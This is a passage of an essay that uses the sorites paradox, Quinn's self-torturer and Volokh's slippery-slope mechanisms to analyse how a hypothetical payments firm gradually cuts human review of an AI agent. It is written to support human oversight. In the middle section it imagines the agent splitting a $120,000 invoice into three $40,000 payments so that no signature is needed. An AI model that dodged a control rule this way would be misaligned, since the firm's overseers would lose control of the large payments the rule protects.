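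Whether or not contextualism is right about language, it describes a common way for a firm to go wrong. At the start, "in control" might mean that someone could stop any bad payment. By month 40 it might mean that someone would notice one within a week. The manager can honestly say every month that the firm is in control, but by month 40 she is claiming less than she did at the start. So she should judge month 40 by the standard the firm wrote down at the start, not by comparison with month 39. If the firm wants a weaker standard, it can adopt one openly.

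Sweeney objects that contextualists must give reasons to believe such shifts happen, beyond their usefulness in solving the sorites, and proposes that vagueness is a matter of what speakers are permitted to say in a context. Raffman's later theory also involves permission. She says that, for a given group of ballerinas, one competent speaker may stop calling people "old" at 33 and another at 32 without either making an error. If "in control" is like that, a manager has to stop somewhere, but she may stop at month 38 or at month 42, and if she stops at 38 she doesn't have to prove that month 39 would have been worse.

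Whether one step makes a difference also depends on the purpose. Graff imagines Smith, who has some grains of coffee. If he wants a drink, it seems absurd that one grain could make the difference between enough and not enough, but one grain obviously could if he wants to tip a finely calibrated balance with a stack of coins on the other pan. The payments firm can check whether its situation is more like the drink or the balance. Suppose its insurer covers fraud only while people review at least 60% of payments. Then the one-point drop from month 40 to month 41 ends the cover.

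### Blaming the logic

Some philosophers keep the premises but deny that the argument is valid. Machina proposed in 1976 that an argument is valid only if its conclusion can never be less true than its least true premise. Even one step fails that test, because C(40) is 0.6 true and the conditional is 0.99 true, but C(41) is only 0.59 true. Edgington, quoted by Keefe, objects that this "leaves us inferentially impotent in the presence of vagueness".

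A less drastic proposal allows single steps but restricts chaining. The idea, as Asgeirsson describes it in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, is that logic can be "pushed too far", because inferences that are fine on their own can combine into one that isn't. The manager could then go from month 40 to month 41 if she had checked month 40 itself. If her belief about month 40 came from a chain of forty inferences, it wouldn't justify a further step. A sensible auditor would ask for the same thing, but the proposal doesn't specify how many inferences are too many.

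Asgeirsson argues that even this change does not solve some puzzles about small steps, which therefore need a separate answer. One is the puzzle of the self-torturer, who takes money for each imperceptible increase in pain.

### Slippery slopes that rest on a heap

Critics of delegation sometimes use the sorites to support a slippery-slope argument. They say that if the firm may leave 1% of actions unchecked, it may leave 2%, and so on to 100%. Since leaving 100% unchecked is absurd, they conclude that the firm may not leave even 1%. Asgeirsson's example is an argument against abortion with the same structure. It assumes that abortion is permissible at some time after conception, moves by tiny steps to the moment before birth, and rejects the assumption to avoid concluding that abortion is permissible then.

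He concludes that a slippery-slope argument that relies on a sorites series in this way always fails. Any workable response to the paradox rejects tolerance, rejects the validity of the reasoning, or accepts the absurd conclusion. The critic needs tolerance to be true and the reasoning to be valid, and so has to blame the first step. But the same reasoning applies to any permission that can shrink or grow by degrees, so always blaming the first step would leave nothing permissible.

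Asgeirsson allows that an argument shaped like a sorites can still be respectable if it rests mainly on evidence about likely consequences. A critic of the step taken in month 1 would need to show, for instance, that firms that stop checking a few payments usually stop checking most of them, or that this firm has never reversed a step. If the evidence is good, the argument doesn't depend on sorites reasoning, and it holds even if there is a sharp line at month 40.

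### When small steps do prove the whole

Some arguments with this shape are sound. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Asgeirsson discusses, gives the example of mathematical induction, which moves from each number to the next without limit. Induction is safe because each step preserves the property exactly. An argument lacks that guarantee if its steps only "hardly ever" make a difference, or make no difference that anyone can see.

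A firm can arrange its delegation so that every step preserves certain properties, which computer scientists call *invariants*. For example, it might require a person's signature on any payment above $100,000 and have its bank reject any such payment that is unsigned. If the rule holds today, and every step leaves both the rule and the bank's enforcement untouched, the rule will still hold after a hundred steps, and the stepwise argument for it is sound. The firm still has to check each step, but small doubts about these checks do little harm. If each check is 99.99% reliable, the rule has at least a 99% chance of still holding after a hundred steps.

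*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes how this might work for AI agents. An institution approves rules instead of individual actions, and the rules define a "delegation envelope". In the deterministic version, an action falls inside the envelope only if it passes four tests, which cover its meaning, evidence and procedure and the institution's authority. The agent may act on its own inside the envelope, must ask at the edge, and must escalate or abstain outside it.

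Many real envelopes are probabilistic, because a system has to use ordinary language, retrieved documents or a model's judgement to infer whether an action passes. The agent may then act if the probability of passing is high enough, and the required probability never falls as actions become more serious. This is a sensible way to set permissions, but it doesn't guarantee that every action stays within bounds. Suppose the payments agent takes 10,000 actions in month 40, people review 6,000, and the other 4,000 each need at least a 0.99 probability of passing. Even if the probabilities are accurate, the expected number of those 4,000 actions that are out of bounds could be as high as 40. A defender therefore can't call such an envelope an invariant, and has to treat each extension of it as an uncertain premise.

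An exact rule also applies only to the cases it specifies. The agent could split a $120,000 invoice into three payments of $40,000 and never need a signature. The rule would hold in every month of the chain while people lost control of the large payments it was meant to protect. A firm that defends its chain with an invariant therefore has to show both that every step preserved the rule and that the rule, as written, still captures what its people meant by control.

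## Adding up the costs that each step treats as negligible

A chain of small steps can turn out badly even if people stay in control throughout. In month 60 the payments firm might still be able to stop any payment, yet have lost more than it has saved, through wrong payments, annoyed suppliers and staff who no longer know the accounts. To find out, the firm has to add up the costs, which is hard if everyone dismissed each one as too small to write down.

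### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) gave this problem its standard form. A man agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may try out and compare different settings before the dial returns to where it was. He then either stays there or permanently moves up one setting, which earns him $10,000. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but at 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to be rid of the device.

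At every setting he seems to have a good reason to go one further, because he feels no worse and gets $10,000. Yet he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, so his preferences are intransitive, meaning that they run in a circle. The orthodox theory of rational choice, on which people should choose whatever has the highest expected value, does not allow such preferences.

The payments firm is in a similar position every month. It saves some reviewers' time, and nothing seems to get worse. It doesn't matter much whether the firm could notice the harm if it tried. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that the puzzle remains even if each step hurts slightly, as long as each payment seems well worth the extra pain.

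Nearly everyone agrees with the advice to turn the dial a few times, take the money and stop, but they disagree about why it is right. A theory has to explain both what is wrong with turning the dial all the way and how it can be rational to refuse any particular $10,000.

### Stopping where you planned to

Quinn answers that the man should make a reasonable plan in advance and keep to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, quotes his view that a reasonable strategy still binds if it correctly anticipated all the facts. If the firm decided in month 0 to stop at 75% review, it should refuse the next step in month 25, even though that step looks as good as the last one.

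Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is wrong with someone who plans to stop at one setting, changes her mind, and stops at the next, where she is richer and cannot feel the difference. Michael Bratman, who also defends plans, replies that a person who abandons her first stopping point has little reason to think she would keep to another, so she should expect to go on to the last setting and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman think a rational person has good reason to expect to stop before then, because she knows the last setting is unacceptable. Whether a real firm can expect that of itself depends on evidence about how firms behave.

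White has a different objection. A man might make no plan, assume he will stop before the pain gets too bad, and end up at 1,000. He has broken no plan, so a theory about keeping plans cannot explain his mistake. His mistake is not simply that he failed to plan, because another man who makes no plan and happens to stop in time avoids it. White proposes judging each choice by the plans that would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not the person adopted one. This standard is useful for judging a firm in hindsight, because a firm that never set a limit cannot defend itself by saying that it never broke one.

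### A bad pattern with no bad step

Tenenbaum and Raffman think that the self-torturer can go wrong without any of his choices being wrong. They compare him to someone writing a book. No particular hour of work is necessary to finish it, and reading one more newspaper article on any given afternoon would make no difference. But a person who always reads one more article never writes the book. Such projects are vague, because no exact amount of work completes them. They say that a vague project requires you to do enough over the whole period, and permits you to work on it at a given moment even when something else would be slightly better. The self-torturer has two such projects, making enough money and living a life fairly free of pain. He is rational if he stops at a point that satisfies both, even if no point is best.

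This account also explains why the same trade can be sensible once but foolish when repeated. In one of its examples, a man with mild chronic back pain should accept $100,000 for a single injection that makes the pain imperceptibly worse. In another, an amnesiac self-torturer forgets the earlier steps and doesn't expect any more. He seems rational even as he ends up in agony.

A firm whose managers change every year can easily lose track of the steps it has already taken. Each new manager inherits an arrangement, treats it as the starting point, and approves one small change. The written table of steps matters because it shows each manager the changes made before they arrived.

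### Looking for the mistake in the steps

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, say that the man's preferences between neighbouring settings contain a mistake. If each setting felt exactly like the one before as he went through them in order, setting 1,000 would feel like setting 0, which contradicts the story. So some step must change how he feels, or at least his chance of feeling a given amount of pain. In their example, setting 10 gives an 82% chance of no discomfort at any moment and an 18% chance of slight discomfort, while at setting 11 the figures are 81% and 19%. Nobody would notice the difference by comparing the two settings once, but the extra chance of discomfort still counts against the $10,000.

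*The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), a blog post that shares its title with Quinn's article, concludes that some setting is best and the man doesn't know which, so he faces an ordinary choice under uncertainty. In the comments, its author adds that the man may be able to learn more by comparing settings that aren't neighbours. If setting 3 feels worse than setting 1 but no different from setting 2, then setting 2 must be worse than setting 1.

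Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt this approach, partly because they find one of its implications hard to believe. If a particular step is a mistake in itself, then it is also a mistake for someone who faces it only once, such as the man with the bad back.

Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* defends the orthodox theory. He gives the self-torturer exact values, with 5 units of benefit for each step and a total harm from pain that grows by about a third with every setting. Net value then rises until setting 10 and falls afterwards, and by setting 16 she is worse off than at the start. So the claim that the next step is always worth taking is false. Elson thinks the claim seems true in the real case for the same reason that one grain never seems to make a heap. Our preferences are too imprecise to pick out a single best setting, so there is a zone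 of settings instead. Every setting outside the zone is definitely worse than some setting inside it, and she can stop at any setting inside. He concedes that he has not dealt with pain increases that are truly imperceptible, because if she feels no worse it is hard to justify refusing the money.

Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, thinks that philosophers have described the puzzle misleadingly. They usually say that a series of rational choices leads the man to an option that serves his preferences worse than the one he started with. But if his preferences run in a circle, they don't rank setting 1,000 far below setting 0. Duncan MacIntosh argues that a man with intransitive preferences should go all the way to setting 1,000. Andreou answers that people appraise options individually as well as in pairs. Someone can judge life at setting 0 fine and life at setting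 1,000 terrible, though no two neighbouring settings differ that much. A manager can apply the same test to month 60 by asking, "Would we accept this arrangement if someone proposed it today?", without comparing it to month 59.

Imperceptible steps are a less serious problem for a firm than for the self-torturer, because money lost to an undetected fraud is still lost, whereas pain that nobody can feel is arguably not pain. Voorhoeve and Binmore's diagnosis therefore fits costs that the firm could measure if it tried. Tenenbaum and Raffman's account fits aims such as keeping enough people who understand the firm's books, since no single resignation defeats that aim and the firm could reasonably stop at any of several points.

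### When the steps do add up

Suppose the firm can put everything it cares about on one scale. Let V(*n*) be the value of the arrangement in which *n* percentage points of review have gone, measured from a *baseline* of full review, so that V(0) = 0. The baseline is the fixed starting point against which the firm measures the whole chain. The *marginal value* of a step is the full change in benefit minus cost that it brings, given the steps already taken. For the move from *n* to *n* + 1, that is V(*n* + 1) − V(*n*). Adding all hundred marginal values gives:

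[V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(100) − V(99)] = V(100) − V(0)

Every term in the middle cancels. If no step has a negative marginal value, V(100) is at least as high as V(0) and every value in between, so the stepwise argument is sound. This holds whether or not the steps are small or anyone notices a difference between them.

The same sum can refute the claim that every step was worth it. If V(100) is −100, the hundred marginal values average −1, so at least one step lost at least one unit. This also applies to the self-torturer, who would return $10 million to undo a thousand steps. If his pain and money can be measured on a single dollar scale, the average step must hurt him by at least $10,000, so he can't also hold that each step's extra pain amounts to much less than that. Tenenbaum and Raffman would deny that such a scale exists for vague projects, and a firm that can't put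 a dollar value on a clear line of accountability may agree with them.

A sound stepwise argument shows only that the end is no worse than any earlier point. The firm might still have made the same savings more safely in another way.

### The review example with values

Suppose each point of review removed saves the firm one unit, perhaps $1,000 a year, and removing *n* points costs everyone affected a total of 0.02*n*² units. The net value is then V(*n*) = *n* − 0.02*n*². The figures are invented, but costs that rise in this way are plausible, because a sensible firm stops reviewing the easiest payments first.

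| Points removed (*n*) | Total benefit | Total cost | V(*n*) | Marginal value of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.98 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | +0.58 |
| 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | −0.02 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | −1.02 |
| 75 | 75 | 112.5 | −37.5 | −2.02 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | −100 | none |

The best place to stop is *n* = 25, where people still review 75% of payments. Each further step loses a little more than the one before. By *n* = 50 the firm has lost everything it gained in the first 25 months. With no review it is 100 units worse off than with full review.

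Missing the best stop by a few points hardly matters, because V is at least 12 anywhere from 20 to 30. The firm can choose a round number in that range without much argument, but it needs to know roughly where the range lies.

Whether it makes sense to stop partway depends on the shape of the cost curve. Tenenbaum and Raffman use smoking as an example. If cigarettes do cumulative damage, a smoker can weigh the pleasure of the next one against a harm that depends on how many came before. If each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, every choice is identical, and the orthodox theory seems to allow only always smoking or never smoking. They think it is obviously rational to smoke a few and quit, and they count this against the theory. The firm faces the same problem if each point of review it removes costs the same. At 0.7 units a point it should remove all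 review, and at 1.3 it should remove none. A manager who wants to stop partway because of cost should therefore check that the costs rise.

A firm could also face a temporary loss that is worth accepting. It might lose 5 units in the first month setting up monitoring that saves 20 later. Elson mentions cases like this, where things get worse before they get better. Stopping at the first losing step is the right rule in the table above, where marginal value only falls, but it isn't always right.

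Managers who have gone too far sometimes argue that they might as well finish. At *n* = 70 the firm has lost 28 units compared with full review. If it can go back to 25, it gains 40.5 units. If it cannot, staying at 70 is still much better than going on to 100. Elson contrasts this with a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a marker made of piled stones, before dark. Half a cairn is useless to him, so once it is too late to finish he should give up and enjoy his evening. "We might as well automate the rest" is a bad argument if the remaining reviewers still catch bad payments, but a good one if the remaining review is as useless as half a cairn, for instance because the few reviewers left no longer understand what they are looking at.

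### Small costs rounded to zero

The addition result requires the full marginal value of every step, and people often leave part of it out. Voorhoeve and Binmore describe one way this happens. When two options differ in several respects, people tend to ignore any respect in which they are similar and decide on the rest. The self-torturer treats the pain at neighbouring settings as similar and the money as different, so he decides based on the money alone. He compares money with money and pain with pain, so he never asks whether $10,000 is worth the extra pain.

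A careful manager can do the same. The saved hours appear in the budget every month, but the costs are scattered over disputed invoices, late corrections and problems that reviewers would have noticed, and a few units of cost look like ordinary variation. Suppose she counts every gain but treats the cost of any step as zero if it is below a certain size. The table shows where she stops.

| Ignores step costs below | Stops at | V(*n*) there |
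|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 25 | 12.5 |
| 2 units | 50 | 0 |
| 3 units | 75 | −37.5 |
| 4 units | 100 | −100 |

The step from *n* to *n* + 1 costs 0.04*n* + 0.02 units, so even the last step, which costs the most, costs only 3.98. A manager who ignores costs below 4 units will therefore take every step and ignore 200 units in total. Ignoring costs below 1 unit does no harm here, because a cost smaller than the gain would not have changed the decision. Ignoring small costs becomes dangerous when the manager is willing to ignore more than the gain from a step.

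Considering the steps in bigger blocks helps. Suppose the same manager, still ignoring any cost below 4 units, considers ten points at a time. The first block costs 2 units, and she ignores the cost. The second costs 6, which she notices but accepts because the block gains 10. The third costs 10 and gains 10, so she has no reason to go on and stops at 20, where V is 12, close to the best she could do.

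Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest measuring every setting from one fixed baseline. The self-torturer imagines herself at setting 0 and asks what payment, to her or from her, would make her indifferent between staying there and moving to another setting. If setting 11 is worth $60,000 to her and she would pay $50,000 to avoid setting 749, then 11 is better than 749, despite the $7.49 million that comes with 749. She should consider the settings out of order, so that she isn't tempted to round off the differences between neighbouring settings again, and use a distant baseline for settings close to 0. Every six months, the firm could likewise compare its current arrangement with the one at month 0 rather than with last month's.

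### Costs that depend on the other steps

A firm can also underestimate the total cost by measuring only the first step. Suppose the firm runs a pilot in month 1 and finds that removing one point of review costs 0.02 units. It multiplies by a hundred, predicts a total cost of 2 units, and expects to be 98 units better off with no review. The measurement is correct, but the actual total is 200 units, because each point costs more to remove when others have already been removed.

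Safeguards that back each other up make this worse. The firm might stop checking new suppliers because it expects a person reviewing the bank details to catch fake ones. Later it might stop reviewing changes to bank details because it expects the check on new suppliers to catch them. Say that dropping either check alone costs 1 unit and dropping both costs 30. If two reports each compare one change with the original arrangement, their estimates will add up to 2 units. But the second step costs 29, and whoever approves it needs to know about the first.

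### Losing the way back

Quinn's rules forbid the self-torturer from ever turning the dial down. In a firm, reversing course can become harder at one particular step without anyone announcing it. Going from 40% review to 39% might mean letting go the last two people who could take over the agent's work. That step saves 1 unit, like the others. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the firm will need to restore review, and doing so without those two people would cost 30 units more, the step has an expected cost of 3 units. No report on the agent's performance will include that cost, because the agent performs the same before and after.

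A firm that is still learning about its agent should place a high value on being able to reverse its steps, because its estimate of the costs may turn out to be wrong. The best stopping point of 25 depends on the figure 0.02. If the true figure were 0.04, the best stopping point would be about 12, and a firm that stopped at 25 would only break even. A firm that can reverse its steps loses little by discovering this late.

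### Costs that fall on other people

Even a manager who never rounds a small cost down to zero and keeps every option open can reach a bad result if part of the cost falls on others. The economist Alfred Kahn named one form of this "the tyranny of small decisions" in 1966. His example, retold in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), is a passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York. It was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The line earned too little to survive and closed in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay.

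Each traveller had decided only how to make one trip. Buying a bus ticket in good weather gave them no way to show how much they valued having a train when the roads were closed. *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) applies the idea to the loss of prime farmland and the mismanagement of the Florida Everglades, and argues that avoiding such damage requires looking at the whole.

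The same thing could happen inside the payments firm. Suppose a central review team gets its budget from the departments that send it work. Each department finds the agent faster and sends the team fewer cases, until the firm closes the team. Every department would have paid something to keep it for emergencies, but none ever faced that choice. Someone responsible for the whole firm has to ask whether the team is worth keeping for emergencies.

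Derek Parfit's harmless torturers, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), are a purer case. A thousand torturers each press a button that raises the current through each of a thousand victims, by too little for any victim to feel the difference. Together they cause every victim severe pain. Parfit holds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

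If tiny increases in pain do count, adding them up leads to the same conclusion. Each torturer adds a thousandth of a severe pain to each of a thousand people, which totals one severe pain, as much as if he had tortured a single victim from start to finish. The harm looks negligible only when he considers one victim at a time.

Small delegations by many firms can have this structure. Say that a step saves a firm 1 unit but adds 5 units of fraud losses, spread evenly over a thousand firms that use the same bank. The firm's own share is 0.005 units, so its accounts correctly show a gain of 0.995. If all thousand firms take the step, each gains 1 and loses 5. More careful bookkeeping won't show a firm the other 4.995 units of loss its step causes, because they are in other firms' books. Each firm has to decide whether to count the losses it causes others, and a firm that counts them should refuse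 the step.

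## Finding what would make one step lead to the next

A firm can work out that it should stop at 75% review and still go past that point, because other people may decide on the next step. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, therefore thinks we should ask whether other people are likely to draw a line between an acceptable step and a worse later one, as well as whether we could draw it.

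He lists ways one decision can make another more likely. He was writing about voters, legislators and judges, and the AI examples below extend his ideas to the payments firm. They show how each mechanism could work there and which records would reveal it, but they aren't evidence that any of them is at work.

The order of events is weak evidence too. If the firm cut review in March and again in June, the first cut may have led to the second, or a better model released in February may have led to both. *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope* (Lister, 2006) raises this problem about the gradual loosening of laws on sexuality. Its evidence for a link is that later decision-makers often cited the earlier decisions as grounds. Most of the mechanisms leave similar evidence.

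### The next step gets cheaper

Taking one step can make the next one cheaper, which wins over people who opposed it only because of the expense. In Volokh's leading example, gun registration makes confiscation cheaper because the government then knows which homes to search. Nobody has to change their mind about whether confiscation is right. The first step may also remove a legal obstacle, since a registration record might give police grounds for a search warrant. Or it may reduce the risk of beginners' mistakes, since voters are more confident that a government could run a large programme once it has learned to run a small one well.

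Before the payments agent can make its first unreviewed payment, the firm has to connect it to the bank, build logs and alarms, and satisfy its auditor. Say that takes four months and $200,000. Raising the share of unreviewed payments from 1% to 2% then takes an engineer ten minutes, because she only has to change a number. The firm can check for this pattern by recording the cost of each extension in its table of steps. If the cost falls sharply after the first row, and the people who used to object to the expense no longer do, the first step is probably making later ones more likely by lowering their cost.

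Volokh suggests asking, before the first step, what information, tools, experience and legal powers it will create, and what else these would make easier. He also mentions deliberately keeping the later step difficult. For example, a city that wants street cameras without face recognition can buy cameras that don't work with face recognition software. The payments firm could arrange for its bank to cap unreviewed payments, so that raising the cap requires a new contract.

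### A vote that goes further than most people want

Some people like both extremes better than the middle. Volokh calls such preferences *multi-peaked*. Most of us assume that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Volokh's example of a multi-peaked preference is a voter who thinks street cameras are a waste of money but who, once the city had bought them, would want it to get as much surveillance out of them as possible.

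Suppose 100 people at the payments firm vote on full review (0), spot checks (A) and no review (B).

| People | First choice | Second | Last | Their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | B | A | Full review is best, but spot checks cost money and catch too little |
| 30 | A | 0 | B | Spot checks are enough, but somebody has to check |
| 35 | B | A | 0 | The less review the better |

Someone proposes replacing full review with spot checks, and the proposal wins 65 to 35. A year later someone proposes ending the spot checks. The 35 people who wanted full review now vote with the 35 who want no review, and the proposal wins 70 to 30. Two majority votes have taken the firm from full review to none, although full review would have won a direct vote between the two at the start by 65 to 35.

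The thirty who like spot checks best decided the first vote and ended up with their last choice. If they had voted against A, it would have lost 65 to 35, and they would have kept full review, their second choice. So if they expect the second vote, they have good reason to vote against their favorite option. Spot checks would not last, so they are choosing between 0 and B, and they prefer 0.

If they do vote that way, the firm keeps full review although 65 people would rather have spot checks. Volokh calls this the *slippery-slope inefficiency*, in which a step that would pass on its merits fails because some of its supporters fear what will follow. Making B less likely can prevent this. He argues that a constitutional right can help both people who want to protect something and those who want to regulate it moderately, because voters who no longer fear a total ban can accept a small restriction.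 At the firm, a rule that ending spot checks takes 75 votes would block B, which gets only 70. The thirty could then vote for A, if they trusted the rule to last.

With these rankings, someone could propose going back from B to full review and win by 65 to 35, and the votes could then go in a circle. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, point out that circles like this often stop at the bottom of the slope because undoing a policy is expensive. If the firm has already dismissed its reviewers, and 16 of the 65 think hiring new ones would cost too much, the proposal fails by 49 to 51.

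All of this depends on which option the people who want full review rank second. If they ranked spot checks second, A would beat B by 65 to 35 and would be stable, because the people in the middle could side with each extreme in turn. A firm can find out by asking everyone to rank all three options before the first vote. Voters who can't find out may use what Volokh calls the ad hominem heuristic, presuming against A if the group proposing it wants B. He thinks this can be rational for a busy voter, although it may make the debate nastier.

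### Halfway arrangements that few people want to keep

Besides the money already spent, voters may like the middle option least because people ignore it, which creates what Volokh calls an enforcement need. He imagines voters who would rather keep marijuana legal but think an unenforced ban teaches contempt for the law. They vote against the ban, but once it passes they vote to enforce it strictly. With their votes, strict enforcement gets 60%. It would have got 50% at the start, too little to pass under his assumptions.

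The payments firm might tell its staff to send routine invoices through the agent but leave the manual option available. Half of them keep paying by hand because they don't trust the agent. Even a manager who never much wanted the agent may think a policy that half the staff ignore is worse than a strict one, and so back a proposal to remove the manual option. Disobedience of the first step then becomes the reason for the second. Disobedience can also lead a firm to increase human oversight. If reviewers skip required checks, for example, the firm may start auditing them.

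A halfway arrangement can also seem unfair. Volokh's example is a state that gives parents vouchers for private schools but excludes religious ones. Once the scheme exists, some voters who would prefer no vouchers at all vote to include religious schools because they think the exclusion is discriminatory. Similarly, if the accounts department may leave small payments unreviewed, the purchasing department will ask why it must still review orders of the same value. It will cite the accounts department's permission and may offer no error figures of its own.

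The people who object to a middle position are sometimes not the ones who chose it. A legislature might want to legalise marijuana and keep advertising for it illegal, but American courts protect advertising much more strongly when the product is legal. Similarly, a firm might exempt one office from review and then find that its parent company requires the same standard in every office. A manager considering an exemption should find out who else has the power to extend it.

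A middle position may also be too hard to administer. According to Volokh, the US Supreme Court once came within one vote of abandoning the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test was so hard to apply. A rule that people must review any "unusual" payment has the same weakness. Somebody has to decide what is unusual, suppliers dispute the decision, and two reviewers classify the same invoice differently. If 300 of the reviewers' 500 hours a month are spent deciding what to review, letting the agent decide becomes tempting. A record of how reviewers spend their time would show the problem long before anyone proposes that.

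### Changes in what people believe

The mechanisms so far work even if everyone's views stay the same, but a step can also change what people think is right or safe. Volokh suggests that someone who knows little about the drug peyote may reason that it is probably dangerous because Congress banned it, probably after consulting experts. He calls this the is-ought heuristic and thinks it is often a sensible way to save time. Likewise, a new employee at the payments firm who sees the agent paying suppliers without review will assume that somebody checked whether this was safe.

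The employee may also assume that the check covered more than it did. Volokh compares two reasons people might infer for red-light cameras. The narrow one is that the government may photograph people who are breaking a traffic law, and the broad one is that it may record anything in a public place. Once people have forgotten the original debate, advocates of wider surveillance can cite the cameras to support the broad reason. Similarly, the firm may have left small payments unreviewed because the bank could recall them within a day, but three years later the staff may remember only that unreviewed payments are fine. To see whether this has happened, the firm can ask people why the current arrangement is safe and compare their answers with the reasons in its table of steps.

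Volokh conjectures that these shifts are more likely when people have no strong feelings on a subject, find it complicated, and trust the institution that decided. Most employees are probably in that position with an AI agent their employer has approved. A first step can also make the next one look moderate. When the options are full review, spot checks and no review, no review is the extreme one. Once spot checks are normal and someone proposes letting the agent set its own spending limits, no review becomes the middle option.

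People can also learn the wrong lesson from a step by crediting it with an improvement that had another cause. If fraud falls by a fifth after the firm cuts review, the agent may be the reason, or the bank may have started checking account names that month. Volokh warns that the people who backed a policy often lead its evaluation, and that its benefits may be easier to see than its drawbacks. Someone who accepts this step but opposes the next should insist on a sound evaluation before agreeing, because they have the most leverage then.

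### Steps too small to argue about

People also let small changes through without forming a view of them. Volokh's example is a ban on .50-caliber rifles, which are so rare that most people would say they didn't much care about the ban. Most people have little time for policy and spend it on large proposals. Volokh adds that journalists rarely want to cover the sixth or seventh step in a series. Opponents of a small change may keep quiet to avoid looking petty, which lets a committed minority get its way.

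This differs from the manager who notices each small loss and rounds it to zero, because here nobody looks. The board of the payments firm might spend an hour on the first cut in review and pass the twentieth in a list of routine items, and the minutes would record how long it discussed each one. A more direct test is to put all the cuts to the board as a single proposal. If the board would have refused them together, and no member can remember being persuaded of the individual cuts, then they passed through inattention.

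### An approval that stretches

Lawyers often warn that a decision will set a precedent. Volokh notes that this warning is weak by itself, because a court can nearly always rest its decision on a narrower reason. If a court lets the government punish racist insults because insults are "low-value speech", that reason also covers flag burning and profanity. The court could say instead that only racist insults are low-value. But later judges may accept that racist insults are low-value and find it arbitrary to stop there, even if the court wrote that its ruling goes no further.

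Lister shows how two careful people can reach a result that neither thinks best. Judge Anna accepts a principle that she thinks supports a first change but not a second. Judge Bob rejects the principle and would have made neither change. But he respects her ruling and thinks her principle supports both changes, so when the second case comes to him, he allows the second change.

At the payments firm, Anna could be a risk officer who exempts small payments from review because "we can undo them", meaning that the bank can recall the money. Bob replaces her. He wouldn't have exempted anything, but he follows her ruling, and since the firm can usually reinstate a cancelled order, he exempts cancellations too. If the approvals cite earlier approvals and each has less evidence about the agent than the last, precedent is making one step lead to the next. Bob could have avoided the second exemption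 by asking Anna what she had meant.

### Who decides, and who seems to be winning

A step can change the outcome of the next vote by changing the makeup of the electorate. Volokh imagines an electorate in which half the voters own guns and a handgun ban is opposed by 52.5% to 47.5%. The legislature then requires costly training for new buyers. Over the years the share of gun owners falls to 40%, and the public now favours a ban by 53% to 47%, although opinion within each group has not changed. A step can also create a new interest group. For example, legal marijuana sales would create an industry with money to lobby for the right to advertise.

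Each cut in review leaves the payments firm with fewer reviewers and more people whose jobs depend on the agent. Because reviewers are the ones who see the agent's mistakes, fewer people can then describe those mistakes to the board. The firm can check whether staffing changes have shifted opinion by breaking opinion down by job. If reviewers and engineers each think what they thought two years ago but the majority view has changed, the change came from the mix of staff.

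Political momentum, in Volokh's sense, depends on how strong a side looks. When the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, supporters took it as proof that the National Rifle Association could lose. A legislator who wasn't sure how risky it was to defy the association could now guess that the risk was lower. Suppose the head of finance publicly opposes the first cut in review and loses. The head of purchasing has the same doubts about the second cut but decides that objecting is pointless. Objections at meetings then stop, while an anonymous survey finds as much doubt as before. If the survey instead finds less doubt, people's attitudes have changed, and momentum is not needed to explain the silence.

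To avoid momentum, Volokh suggests a package in which each side wins something. The firm could cut review of small payments and increase it for new suppliers in the same decision, so that nobody concludes that one side always wins.

### Slopes made of arguments and rules

Rizzo and Whitman study settings where people must justify their decisions, such as law and ethics. They say that in these settings, accepting one argument makes people more likely to accept the next, and they describe four ways this can happen. To predict where the arguments will lead, you have to know which ones the people involved find persuasive.

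One way a step can lead to the next is through precedent, which carries out the sorites argument in practice. Suppose every payment has a score from 1, clearly safe to leave unreviewed, down to 0, clearly unsafe. Managers treat similar payments alike, and they count two payments as similar if their scores differ by less than 0.1. They first exempt a payment that scores 0.95 from review. The next scores 0.90, so they exempt that too. If the scores keep falling by 0.05, they exempt a payment that scores 0.10 seventeen decisions after the first. As with the heap, the same reasoning also works in reverse, and starting from a clearly unsafe payment would lead them to review nearly everything. Comparing every later payment with the first one would limit exemptions to scores above 0.85.

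Another mechanism works through incentives. Rizzo and Whitman imagine a country that pays for everyone's healthcare, so that taxpayers bear the cost of other people's risky habits and begin to support rules about diet that they would not have wanted before. At the payments firm, cutting review might let forged invoices through, and the losses would lead the firm to want a second agent to screen invoices. If that agent wrongly blocks honest suppliers, someone will propose a third to handle the complaints. This kind of chain shows up in the purchase requests, where each one is meant to solve a problem caused by the last purchase.

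Separate approvals can also combine badly. In their example, 51% of voters support more generous welfare, and once it exists, a different 51% support tighter limits on immigration to protect it. The country gets both, though 98% of voters would have preferred neither. The payments firm could likewise drop two checks that back each other up, each in a separate decision. A quick test is to look for a single document that approves the combination, which often won't exist.

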